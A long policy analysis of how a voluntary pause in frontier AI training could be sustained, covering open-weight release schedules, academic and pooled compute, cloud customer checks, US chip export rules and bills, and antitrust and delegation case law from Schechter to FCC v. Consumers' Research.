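The Manhattan Institute proposes that companies wanting antitrust protection to cooperate should promise in return to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have passed each one. The institute worries that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones, and that developers avoid American models partly because they cannot plan around occasional releases.

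The protection it describes would let companies cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. A joint slowdown goes further, so Congress would have to name it separately.

The proposal would help a pause in one respect. If good American models were free to download, some customers would use them instead of switching to Moonshot or Zhipu, and those two companies would earn less from the pause.

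However, if the schedule depends on a model's age, slowing the signatories brings the published models closer to the frontier. If each signatory must publish a model 12 months after its launch, then at the normal pace of progress the published model trails the frontier by 12 months and is of little use to Chinese developers who are closer than that. If the signatories move at half speed, it trails by only six months of normal progress. Under a full halt the gap disappears, and after a year the signatories would have to publish the best models in the world. In general, a model published after T months is T × r months of normal progress behind the frontier, where r is the signatories' speed during the pause as a fraction of their normal speed.

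The evaluators could stop a release that looked dangerous, but repeated interruptions would take away the predictability that the schedule was supposed to give developers. Tying releases to a gap in capability would work better. A signatory might be allowed to publish any model that scored at least 14 points below the leader on Epoch's index, which is roughly a year of progress. The required gap would stay the same however fast the leading models improved.

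That would defeat another of the institute's aims, which is to make American open models strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, the best of which trail the frontier by much less than a year. A release that beat Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to be closer to the frontier than Kimi is, and it would give all other outside developers a better starting point than they have now. The institute itself thinks there may be only a narrow range of releases that are competitive, safe and no threat to the companies' trade secrets, and a pause would narrow that range further.

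### Holding back weights above a capability level

A third approach leaves most open models alone and restricts only the most dangerous. In 2024 NTIA, the US Commerce Department's adviser on telecommunications and the internet, recommended that the federal government define which models should undergo testing before their weights become widely available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to releases instead of a choice between open and closed. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, would set stricter conditions as models become more capable and might eventually limit some weights to verified users.

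Developers of open models have accepted some need for caution. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges that release is irreversible, and describes safety testing followed by release in stages, so that defenders can prepare. Amodei wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but would exempt less capable models from startups and universities.

Testing an open model properly means testing what others could turn it into. OpenAI did this before it published its gpt-oss models in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. The retrained model was weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the level OpenAI classed as high risk. Another open model already did about as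 well on most biological tests, and OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little risk.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that a federal test of a published model could be out of date within days, because others will modify the model and connect it to new tools. That is a good reason to set the release level some distance below the dangerous one, but a weaker reason to skip the test, since a model that fails on the day of release will not become safer afterwards.

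A limit on publishing weights stops a dangerous model from spreading to people no agreement could reach, but unlike a limit on training, it does not stop the developer from improving the model in private. Zhipu is selling GLM-5.4 without publishing its weights and, according to Xataka, expects its next, much larger model soon. Even if Zhipu fully complied with a limit on publishing weights, it could catch up with the signatories just as quickly, and they would face the same pressure to end the pause.

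A weights limit is still the easier of the two to extend to China. Anyone can check compliance by looking at what a developer has uploaded. The limit also leaves the developer free to earn money from its best model, and Zhipu has already accepted delays of this kind. Xataka mentions that Chinese researchers have proposed making security work a precondition for all open releases. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with Beijing may be possible because China also wants to prevent biological weapons. None of this shows that Moonshot or DeepSeek would join.

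### How much computing university groups have

University researchers rarely have enough computing power to train a large model. In 2024 Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, mostly at Brown University, surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. Respondents commonly had one to eight chips for days or weeks at a time, and only about a tenth could use Nvidia H100 chips. About two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower. The sample is small, and better-equipped groups may have been less likely to respond.

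The same researchers then tested such equipment and estimated that four chips could reproduce Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro has 2,800 times as many parameters.

Some universities and public research centres have far more. Princeton bought 300 H100s in 2024. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same generation, and JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000. The table again assumes that each chip runs at 40% of its rated speed, and also assumes that the whole machine does nothing else.

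| Machine | Chips | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of a typical academic allocation | 8 | About 990 years | About 9,900 years |
| Princeton's 2024 cluster | 300 | About 26 years | About 260 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | About 1.5 years | About 15 years |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | About 4 months | About 3.3 years |

JUPITER alone could finish the smaller run within a year, but climate scientists, physicists and many others share it. An AI project with a tenth of the machine for a year could reach about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2025, as part of a Swiss national effort, EPFL, ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,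 a sixteenth of the smaller run.

### What universities contribute

University groups matter to a pause mainly through the methods they publish, since a better method lets everyone do more with the same chips.

Tri Dao and his colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo developed FlashAttention in 2022 to speed up attention, the step in which a model relates each token to all the others. Chips were spending much of that step moving data in and out of memory. FlashAttention reorganised the calculation to move less data while producing exactly the same result. The team trained one standard language model 15% faster than the existing speed record and sped up GPT-2 by up to three times. AI companies around the world adopted the method.

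The second example is vLLM, a program from the University of California, Berkeley. Running a model for many users at once wastes memory, because the software reserves space for answers whose length is not known in advance. In 2023 researchers at the university borrowed a technique from operating systems, dividing that memory into small pages and allotting them as needed. vLLM served two to four times as many requests as earlier systems at the same speed of response. When the Chinese developer Moonshot published its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, Huawei, also a Chinese company, announced that its own chips could run the model through a version of vLLM, TechNode reported.

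A pause among companies would not affect this work. In the catch-up model, it belongs to the part of an outsider's progress that does not depend on the frontier, so d is lower than an estimate based only on distilled data. Signatories could use the new methods too, but during a halt only for serving customers and safety research, while an outside developer would use them immediately in its next model.

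Limiting academic publication would be a poor remedy. It would face serious constitutional objections in the United States, and researchers abroad would keep publishing. It would also cut off the outside study of model safety that the signatories say they want more of.

### Training pooled across many sites

Groups with small clusters could in principle combine them over the internet. But in ordinary training the chips exchange updates after every step, which is practical inside a data centre and far too slow between cities. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a way around this called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps and only then shares the combined change from those steps. In their tests with eight groups of chips, the model was as good as one trained the ordinary way, and the sites exchanged 500 times less data.

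Others have since used related methods on a larger scale. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s in five countries. In March 2026 the Covenant AI project finished Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, on chips that independent contributors supplied over the internet. By the same rule of six, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP and Covenant-72B nearly 5 × 10²³.

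Pooled training therefore grew about eightfold in 16 months, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP was still about 200 times larger. At that rate, pooled projects would reach 10²⁶ around the middle of 2029. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest pooled runs had grown by a factor of about 20 a year since 2020, which would move the date up to early 2028. Both dates assume that contributors keep supplying more and better chips, which gets harder once volunteers have to provide thousands of them.

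Pooled training from scratch is therefore a minor worry for a pause of a year or two. In the near term, developers are more likely to pool computing to train a published model further. This needs much less computing, and much of reinforcement learning consists of the model attempting tasks, which many separate sites can run at once. Prime Intellect tried this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. No single supplier sees the whole of a pooled run, which is one reason rules based on computing become less effective.

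### Research exemptions in the EU and New York

Lawmakers who regulate AI usually exempt some research, though the exemptions vary. The EU AI Act does not apply to models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", whoever develops them. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

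New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version passed in 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. Under that version, a company that acquired all the rights to a university's model would take on the developer's duties. Amendments in 2026 rewrote many of the Act's definitions, so a university would need to check the current text before relying on the exclusion.

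| | EU AI Act | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What earns the exemption | The purpose of the model, or the fact that it is not yet on the market | Being an accredited college or university engaged in academic research |
| Company laboratory doing research before a launch | Largely exempt | Not exempt |
| University selling access to a model | Not exempt | Probably not exempt, since a sale is hard to call academic research |

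Today the exemptions make almost no difference to the frontier, because hardly any university can build a model large enough to trigger the heaviest duties. The first project to need an exemption would probably be a European one using a national supercomputer. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Apertus stayed below that threshold, but a year of training on a tenth of JUPITER would exceed it. Such a project could claim the research exemption if it used the model only for scientific research. Its position would be much less clear if it published the weights for anyone to use, because the Act treats even a free model as being on the market if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity.

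If Congress wrote a pause into law and copied either exemption, the law would have a gap. The European version would exempt a company that trained a powerful model and kept it for its own research, which is the activity that raises concerns about recursive self-improvement. The New York version would cover that company but might let it pay a university to do the training.

A university group could also cross the limit without much compute, by taking an open model just below it and training it further on a few dozen chips. A workable exemption would let the group do the experiment and publish the method, but would end if the group released weights above the limit or gave them to a company.

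## Cloud and chip suppliers that have not signed

Almost every developer that has not signed depends on another company for chips. Start-ups and university groups rent chips in cloud companies' data centres. The few developers with their own data centres still buy most of their chips from Nvidia. A supplier that checked its customers could notice a planned training run when the customer placed an order, and could refuse it.

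*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how such checks could work. It presents cloud companies as a good place to apply rules because a large cluster is hard to hide, chips are easy to count, and the owner can lock a customer out. It compares their role to that of banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. Far fewer companies can host a frontier training run than can run a bank, so a regulator would have few suppliers to supervise. Most cloud customers use too little computing to need checking.

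### Suppliers and their ties to the signatories

Google and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, so a pause among its signatories would include two of the largest suppliers. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and rents them out alongside Nvidia's. The other large American suppliers did not sign, though most of them have money at stake in a company that did.

| Supplier | What it supplies | Signed the Accord | Ties to signatories |
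|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud computing, its own chips | Yes | Runs a frontier laboratory; part-owner of Anthropic |
| Nvidia | Chips | Yes | Sells to nearly every developer and invests in several |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, its own chips | No | $8 billion invested in Anthropic by the end of 2024; $38 billion contract with OpenAI in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | No | About 27% of OpenAI after its 2025 restructuring; a large contract with Anthropic |
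| Oracle | Cloud computing | No | A contract with OpenAI worth a reported $300 billion |
| CoreWeave | Cloud computing for AI | No | Nvidia owns shares; contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion by September 2025 |
| AMD | Chips | No | OpenAI gained the right in 2025 to buy up to about 10% of the company |

The sums date from when the companies or the press announced each deal, and later deals may have changed them.

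Oracle and CoreWeave build no frontier models, but they rely heavily on signatories as customers. If OpenAI needed less computing during a pause, both would look for other tenants to cover the cost of data centres they built largely with borrowed money. Long contracts would delay this, because a customer usually owes the agreed payments whether or not it uses the chips. A signatory paying for idle chips would want to sublet them, and a developer that had not signed would be an obvious customer.

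Google already supplies TPUs to one of the outsiders, Safe Superintelligence, as it announced in April 2025. If Google had to check that customer's work, it would learn about a potential rival's research, so the details would have to go to someone outside Google's laboratory. Microsoft has the opposite conflict when it checks OpenAI, because it profits from OpenAI's progress. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud company and a developer with such close ties have unusually strong reasons to agree on false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for cloud companies.

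Microsoft and Amazon are also the best-equipped American developers that have not signed. A rule that covered only computing sold to customers would miss the models they train for themselves, so Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use like a sale.

China has large cloud companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but they too want American chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's AI chips total 4% of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026 and 2% in 2027. For now, a US rule attached to the chips can affect many foreign data centres that a rule on American cloud companies would not.

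### A customer check, step by step

Cloud companies already collect customers' names, billing addresses, bank details, tax numbers and login locations, but customers can falsify much of this. For the few who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, Heim and colleagues recommend the closer scrutiny that banks give to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's real owners. During a pause, the provider would also need to know whether the customer, or any company that controls it, had accepted the limits.

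To notice a large order, the provider lists the types and numbers of chips that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time. It then calculates the most computing each customer could have used, applying the earlier formula for training compute with the rental period as the training time. This requires only billing data, which a customer can hardly alter. For example, a customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 180 days could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% of the rated speed, so it could not have completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

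The order size that should prompt a provider to act depends on how efficiently it assumes developers use their chips. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, while the calculation used earlier for compute limits gives about 32,000. A provider that acted only on orders of 60,000 chips or more would miss a developer that used its chips efficiently. The provider should track how fast a customer is computing as well as the total, because a developer could do part of a run with one provider and continue it with another.

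The provider asks the customer to declare what the computing is for, then compares the declaration with what its equipment records. If a customer claims to be training several small models, for example, the machines should not all be working together on one job.

**Classify the work.** Heim and colleagues distinguish four stages of AI work: experiments on a model's design, the main training run, further training, and running the finished model for users. They wrote that a frontier training run in 2024 would probably occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between the machines and little contact with the internet. Providers can see these patterns without reading the customer's code or data:

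| Information | Do providers have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, probably by making the work slower |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers collect it | Yes, probably by making the work slower |
| Code, training data and settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

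In one set of experiments, researchers trained a classifier on records from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. It identified a job's type of AI model with 95% accuracy. Other teams classified other kinds of computing work about as accurately, some using only data on electricity use. The researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a few types of equipment, so accuracy at a commercial provider could be lower.

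Even at 95% accuracy, most alerts would be false, because frontier training runs are rare. If a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs in a year and 10 of them are frontier training runs, a classifier that is right 95% of the time would catch nine or ten of those runs and wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990 jobs. Five out of six alerts would be false, and each one could lead to an accusation against a customer. The provider would have to investigate each alert by comparing it with the size of the order and the customer's declaration before telling a regulator.

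Cloud providers can already suspend any account. They could also reduce the number of chips a customer can use, stop a single job, or hold it while they make enquiries, as a bank holds a suspicious payment. Heim and colleagues prefer providers to keep most of the data themselves and report only on reasonable suspicion. A stricter version would require a developer to show proof of government notification or approval before receiving the chips.

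A provider that knows only how much computing a customer used cannot tell which data went into a model or which safety tests it passed. Some chips, including the H100, can run work in a sealed area and issue a tamper-resistant statement about it. A developer might use this to prove it stayed below a limit without showing anyone its code. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested the idea in commercial use.

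Training has also changed since Heim and colleagues described its typical pattern, because developers now put much more computing into reinforcement learning. Most of that computing goes into running the model on practice tasks, which looks a good deal like serving customers. If a pause let companies keep selling their existing models but forbade them to improve those models, the cloud provider would have to tell training from customer use on the same machines.

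### The US customer rule and the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The proposal drew on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A separate part of that order told owners of very large clusters, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips, to report the clusters' locations.

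Critics of the proposal said that checking every foreign customer, however small, would invade privacy and drive business abroad. The Department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Trump left in place the other legal basis for the identity checks, a January 2021 order on malicious cyber activity, but the Department does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

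Even if the rule had been finished, it would not have covered American developers who had not signed, because it applied only to foreign customers. Biden's order relied on domestic developers to report their own training runs. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to check domestic customers too, so that the government could compare the companies' reports with the developers' own.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's administration published in January 2025, was broader. It limited exports of advanced chips to most countries, which it sorted into three tiers, and controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026, including the tiers and the control on weights. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes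 the withdrawal as stating that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The document that withdrew the Diffusion Rule also created a working customer check, aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, released it on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country. A subsidiary in a third country counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

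The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 TPP, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The limit is therefore far below the computing power a single rented cluster would need to train a frontier model.

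The rule makes it hard for suppliers to remain ignorant of what their customers do:

- BIS expects a chip exporter to keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls those customers. If a centre withholds the information, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.
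- The rule counts computing that a company from a restricted country receives through an intermediary. It also covers a customer that trains models on that company's behalf.
- A data centre that already has the chips may need a licence if it later starts renting them to such a company. Centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

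BIS decides on applications case by case, so a Chinese developer may still get permission. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, is exempt if the data centre files a notice.

Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, because the government considers the risk of diversion high there. American companies that ship chips to their own operations in those countries are exempt if they report the chips' type, quantity and destination each month. Those reports come close to a register of who holds advanced chips, but only for five countries.

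For a pause, the rule's main strength is that it avoids the hardest step of the customer check, which is determining whether the customer is training a model. Apart from the exemption for recommendation systems, the data centre only has to find out who its customer is and how much it rents. This also limits the rule's use, because the restriction depends on the country where the customer has its headquarters, so Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and Mistral can rent as many chips as they can pay for.

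### Chip bills in the defence package

Congress is considering further controls on exports to China. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that act every year for half a century, but as of early December it had not voted on the final text.

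**The Chip Security Act** would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The Commerce Department could choose among methods including inspections, company statements, and location signals sent by the chips. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

**The AI Overwatch Act** would make the Department notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain exports to China, giving Congress time to block the licence. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 2 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

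The Match Act would tighten limits on the machines China needs to make its own chips, which matters to the Dutch manufacturer ASML.

Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) notes that Amodei supports all three. The industry has argued about whether tracking chips is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

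Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text asks for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise ones, so a smuggler could move the evidence before the inspectors came. The Department could fix this when it writes the detailed requirements.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Department license the rental of computing itself where the use could pose a serious risk to national security. The November rule relies on controls on the chips, so the bill would give it a firmer and wider basis. The GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia helped to keep out of last year's defence package, would have made a pause harder to sustain by giving American buyers, including start-ups outside the agreement, first claim on advanced chips.

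None of these bills would require a cloud company to ask an American customer what it was training. Location tracking would help keep Chinese developers short of chips, which would lengthen the time they need to catch up, but it would show only where a chip was, not what it was running.

### Why signatories cannot cut off outsiders by agreement

The signatories might try to fill that gap themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could, for example, agree with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle that none of them would rent more than 10,000 chips to a developer that had not joined the pause. The agreement would probably work for a while, since an American start-up would struggle to find that many chips elsewhere. But it would also be a group boycott, and the start-up could sue all six companies.

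A company acting alone may usually choose its customers, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). Amazon could decide for its own reasons to stop hosting large training runs and put that in its terms of service. A supplier as dominant as Nvidia has less freedom, because if it cut off a customer to protect its own market position, that could count as unlawful monopolisation. Any supplier takes a legal risk if it refuses a customer after discussions with others who stand to gain from the refusal.

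Safety has been a weak defense in such cases. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer claimed that a gas industry association, whose members included utilities and rival manufacturers, had twice refused to approve its burner after unfair tests. The utilities then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead. A cloud company that denied chips to a developer because an industry body had not approved the developer's model would be in much the same position as those utilities.

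In 1941, the Court had already ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild argued that it was stopping an unfair practice. The Court replied that even if the copying was wrongful, the guild could not set up its own system to punish it.

Later decisions are less strict. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), judges have usually condemned boycotts automatically only when the companies involved have market power or control something their rivals need to compete. This helps little here, because the largest cloud companies control such a resource. A deal between one signatory and one supplier would face the milder test. But in 2000 a federal appeals court found a single conspiracy behind separate deals between Toys "R" Us and toy makers. Each toy maker had agreed to withhold products from discount warehouses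 on the understanding that the others would too. Signatories that approached their cloud providers one by one could face the same finding.

An antitrust exemption that let companies limit their own training might not let them deny computing to others. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to a Dallas securities dealer, without giving him a reason or a hearing. The exchange argued that federal law gave it the job of regulating its members. The Court accepted that such a law might protect some self-regulation, but only "to the minimum extent necessary", and it refused to protect this cut-off. Congress would therefore have to expressly exempt refusals to supply computing, and would be wise to require published criteria, notice and a right of appeal.

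The problem also affects clauses that look harmless. A promise among signatories not to sublet their idle chips to outsiders is a joint refusal to deal, even though each could refuse on its own.

Informal encouragement from the White House would not give suppliers antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of scheming to keep petrol prices up argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant immunity that Congress had not authorised.

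### What a government order would change

A binding order removes the boycott claim because a supplier that obeys it has not agreed with other suppliers to refuse customers. For example, a data centre in Malaysia needs no agreement with its competitors to turn away a Chinese customer under the November rule. An order also solves a commercial problem, because a cloud company that refused a run of 10²⁶ operations on its own would lose about $140 million of business to a competitor.

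The government's existing powers are much stronger over foreign customers than over American ones. Emergency economic powers let the President restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency, and export controls cover chips sent abroad. The Defense Production Act can compel companies to supply information, but Heim and colleagues found that it falls short of a system for continuous reporting and checking. They also found no explicit authority to make a cloud company stop a training run because the model might be dangerous later. An order covering American companies that have not signed would therefore need new legislation.

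Such a law would still leave gaps, because a developer that owns its data centre has no cloud provider to check it. Mistral, for example, announced in 2025 that it would build a data centre near Paris. For such a developer, the last chance for a supplier to intervene is the sale of the chips. Heim and colleagues mention a registry of chip sales and transfers as one way to track the chips.

Customers who dislike American checks may also turn to foreign cloud companies. Heim and colleagues suggest giving countries access to advanced chips only if they adopt similar checks, much as access to US banking depends on meeting international standards against money laundering. That would work only while the United States and its allies make the best chips, and it could reduce their chip companies' sales.

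A customer can also disguise a training run by dividing it among several cloud providers, much as bank clients split payments to stay below a reporting limit. Providers could detect some of these divided runs by sharing limited information about their customers, but a law would also have to authorise that exchange because the providers compete with one another.

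## Extending an industry agreement by law to firms that did not sign

A cloud company takes little legal risk in refusing to serve a developer when the law requires it to. New legislation could go further and make the signatories' terms binding on every developer in the country. The United States tried this with whole industries during the Depression. The Supreme Court struck down two such schemes in 1935 and 1936, then upheld two similar ones in 1939 and 1940. The differences between the rejected and upheld schemes determine how an AI version would have to work.

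### The Recovery Act codes

The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 let trade associations write "codes of fair competition" covering matters such as wages, hours and selling practices. The President could approve a code, change it, or write one himself. An approved code applied to the whole trade, and breaking it was a crime that carried a fine of up to $500 a day. The Act also exempted the codes from antitrust law, so a single approval let companies cooperate and bound their rivals to the same rules. More than 500 industries had codes within two years.

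One code covered the live poultry trade in and around New York City. The associations behind it represented about 90% of the trade. The code set a 40-hour week and a minimum wage of 50 cents an hour, and it required slaughterhouses to sell chickens by the coop or half coop. The Schechter family, who ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, ignored these rules. A jury convicted them on 18 counts, ten of them for letting customers pick individual birds.

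In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held the code invalid. The government had defended the codes as a form of voluntary cooperation. The Court answered that the Act did much more than give associations "privileges or immunities", because the codes were laws "binding equally those who assent and those who do not assent". An antitrust exemption for a pause would be such a privilege, but extending the pause to companies that refused to sign would raise the question on which the Schechters won.

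They won because Congress had handed over the power to make law without saying what the law should achieve. The Act never defined "fair competition", and its stated aims ran from raising wages to conserving natural resources. The President had to find that the association was representative, that the code did not promote monopoly, and that it would help carry out the Act's aims. The Court treated this last finding as little more than an opinion. By contrast, the commission that regulated railways had to hold hearings and support its orders with evidence.

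The Court also rejected the argument that the economic crisis justified the scheme. "Extraordinary conditions do not create or enlarge constitutional power," it wrote, and the same reasoning would apply to a government that called AI an emergency. The Court's other ground was that selling chickens in Brooklyn was not interstate commerce. That ground matters much less now, because from 1937 the justices read Congress's power over commerce far more broadly, and AI developers sell across the country.

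### A competitor may not hold the power

Congress tried again with coal in a 1935 Act. The producers of more than two thirds of the nation's soft coal, together with the unions of more than half its miners, could agree on maximum hours for the entire industry. Similar majorities could set minimum wages in each district. Every producer owed a 15% tax on its sales, but the government refunded nine tenths of it to producers that accepted the industry code. The government and its contractors also refused to buy coal from producers that rejected the code.

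In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court majority called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private persons whose interests might conflict with those of others in the same business. Producers disagreed about the code because some competed only with other coal companies, while others also competed with gas and electricity. The Court held that nobody may be given power to regulate the business of another, "and especially of a competitor".

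The government had argued that an agreement among the majority was only an event that brought Congress's law into effect. Chief Justice Hughes, who would have upheld other parts of the Act, replied in a separate opinion that this reasoning would allow any private order to become law by being treated as an event.

*A Modest Revision of Accepted Wisdom* (2017), a post on the constitutional law blog Balkinization, reads *Carter Coal* as a ruling more about due process (the right to fair treatment by the state) than about the separation of powers. On that reading, Congress cannot rescue such a scheme just by writing a clearer standard, because a rival would still be applying it.

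Courts still apply this principle. A 2008 law let Amtrak, the national passenger railway, help write performance standards that affected the freight railways whose tracks it shares. If Amtrak and its federal regulator disagreed, an arbitrator could decide. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that this violated due process because Amtrak had a commercial interest in the outcome. Two years later the same court accepted the scheme without the arbitrator, because the regulator could then reject any standard it opposed.

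### Why the milk and coal orders survived

The closest American precedent for extending an agreement to companies that decline to sign is a 1937 law that let the Secretary of Agriculture set the minimum prices milk dealers in a region had to pay farmers. The Secretary would normally seek an agreement with the dealers. If half of them refused, he could impose similar terms on all of them by order, provided the President agreed and two thirds of the farmers approved.

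The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the New York order in *United States v. Rock Royal Co-operative* (1939). The statute defined its goal, restoring farmers' purchasing power to that of an earlier base period, and listed the terms an order could contain. Officials held hearings in five towns and cities, starting on 16 May 1938, and collected nearly 3,000 pages of testimony. The Secretary published his findings and invited further comment before issuing the order on 15 August. Dealers could take objections to him and then to court.

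The justices allowed the farmers' vote, reasoning that Congress could have imposed the order without one and so could also make the order depend on the farmers' approval. The farmers could accept or block terms that the Secretary had written, whereas the coal producers in *Carter Coal* had written the terms themselves.

The second coal law, also from 1937, came nearer to industry self-government. Boards of producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Companies outside the code paid a tax of 19.5% on their sales. In *City of Atlanta v. National Bituminous Coal Com'n* (1939), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia approved the price rules, noting that the Act set out a procedure for finding facts. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission set the prices and the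 producers worked under it.

Orders of this kind still govern milk and some fruit and nuts, but the Court limited them in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). It held that the government had to pay for the raisins it took under an order that made growers hand over 47% of a year's crop to keep it off the market. The Court distinguished this from a limit on how much growers could produce. A pause order that stopped training would resemble the production limit, while one that took over a developer's chips would probably require compensation.

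### What the 2025 decision adds

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) tested the same idea on a modern agency. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. The Universal Service Administrative Company, a private body with industry representatives on its board, calculates the rate the companies pay. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can revise the calculation before it takes effect, as the law firm Venable (2025) explains.

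The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the majority found that the FCC kept all decision-making authority and used the company only for "non-binding advice". Casemine's *"Qualitative Sufficiency" as an Intelligible Principle*, a legal commentary, treats the ruling as following *Sunshine Anthracite* rather than *Carter Coal*.

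Two parts of the decision would help an AI order. The majority accepted a standard with no numerical limit because Congress had named the beneficiaries and the kinds of service, and told the FCC to raise only what was "sufficient". It also rejected the argument that a broad grant of power to an agency and the agency's reliance on a private company, each constitutional alone, could be unconstitutional together. A law that let an agency act on terms drafted by AI companies would combine the same two elements. However, three justices dissented, and a law that gave an agency vague authority over a whole technology might lose some of the majority's votes.

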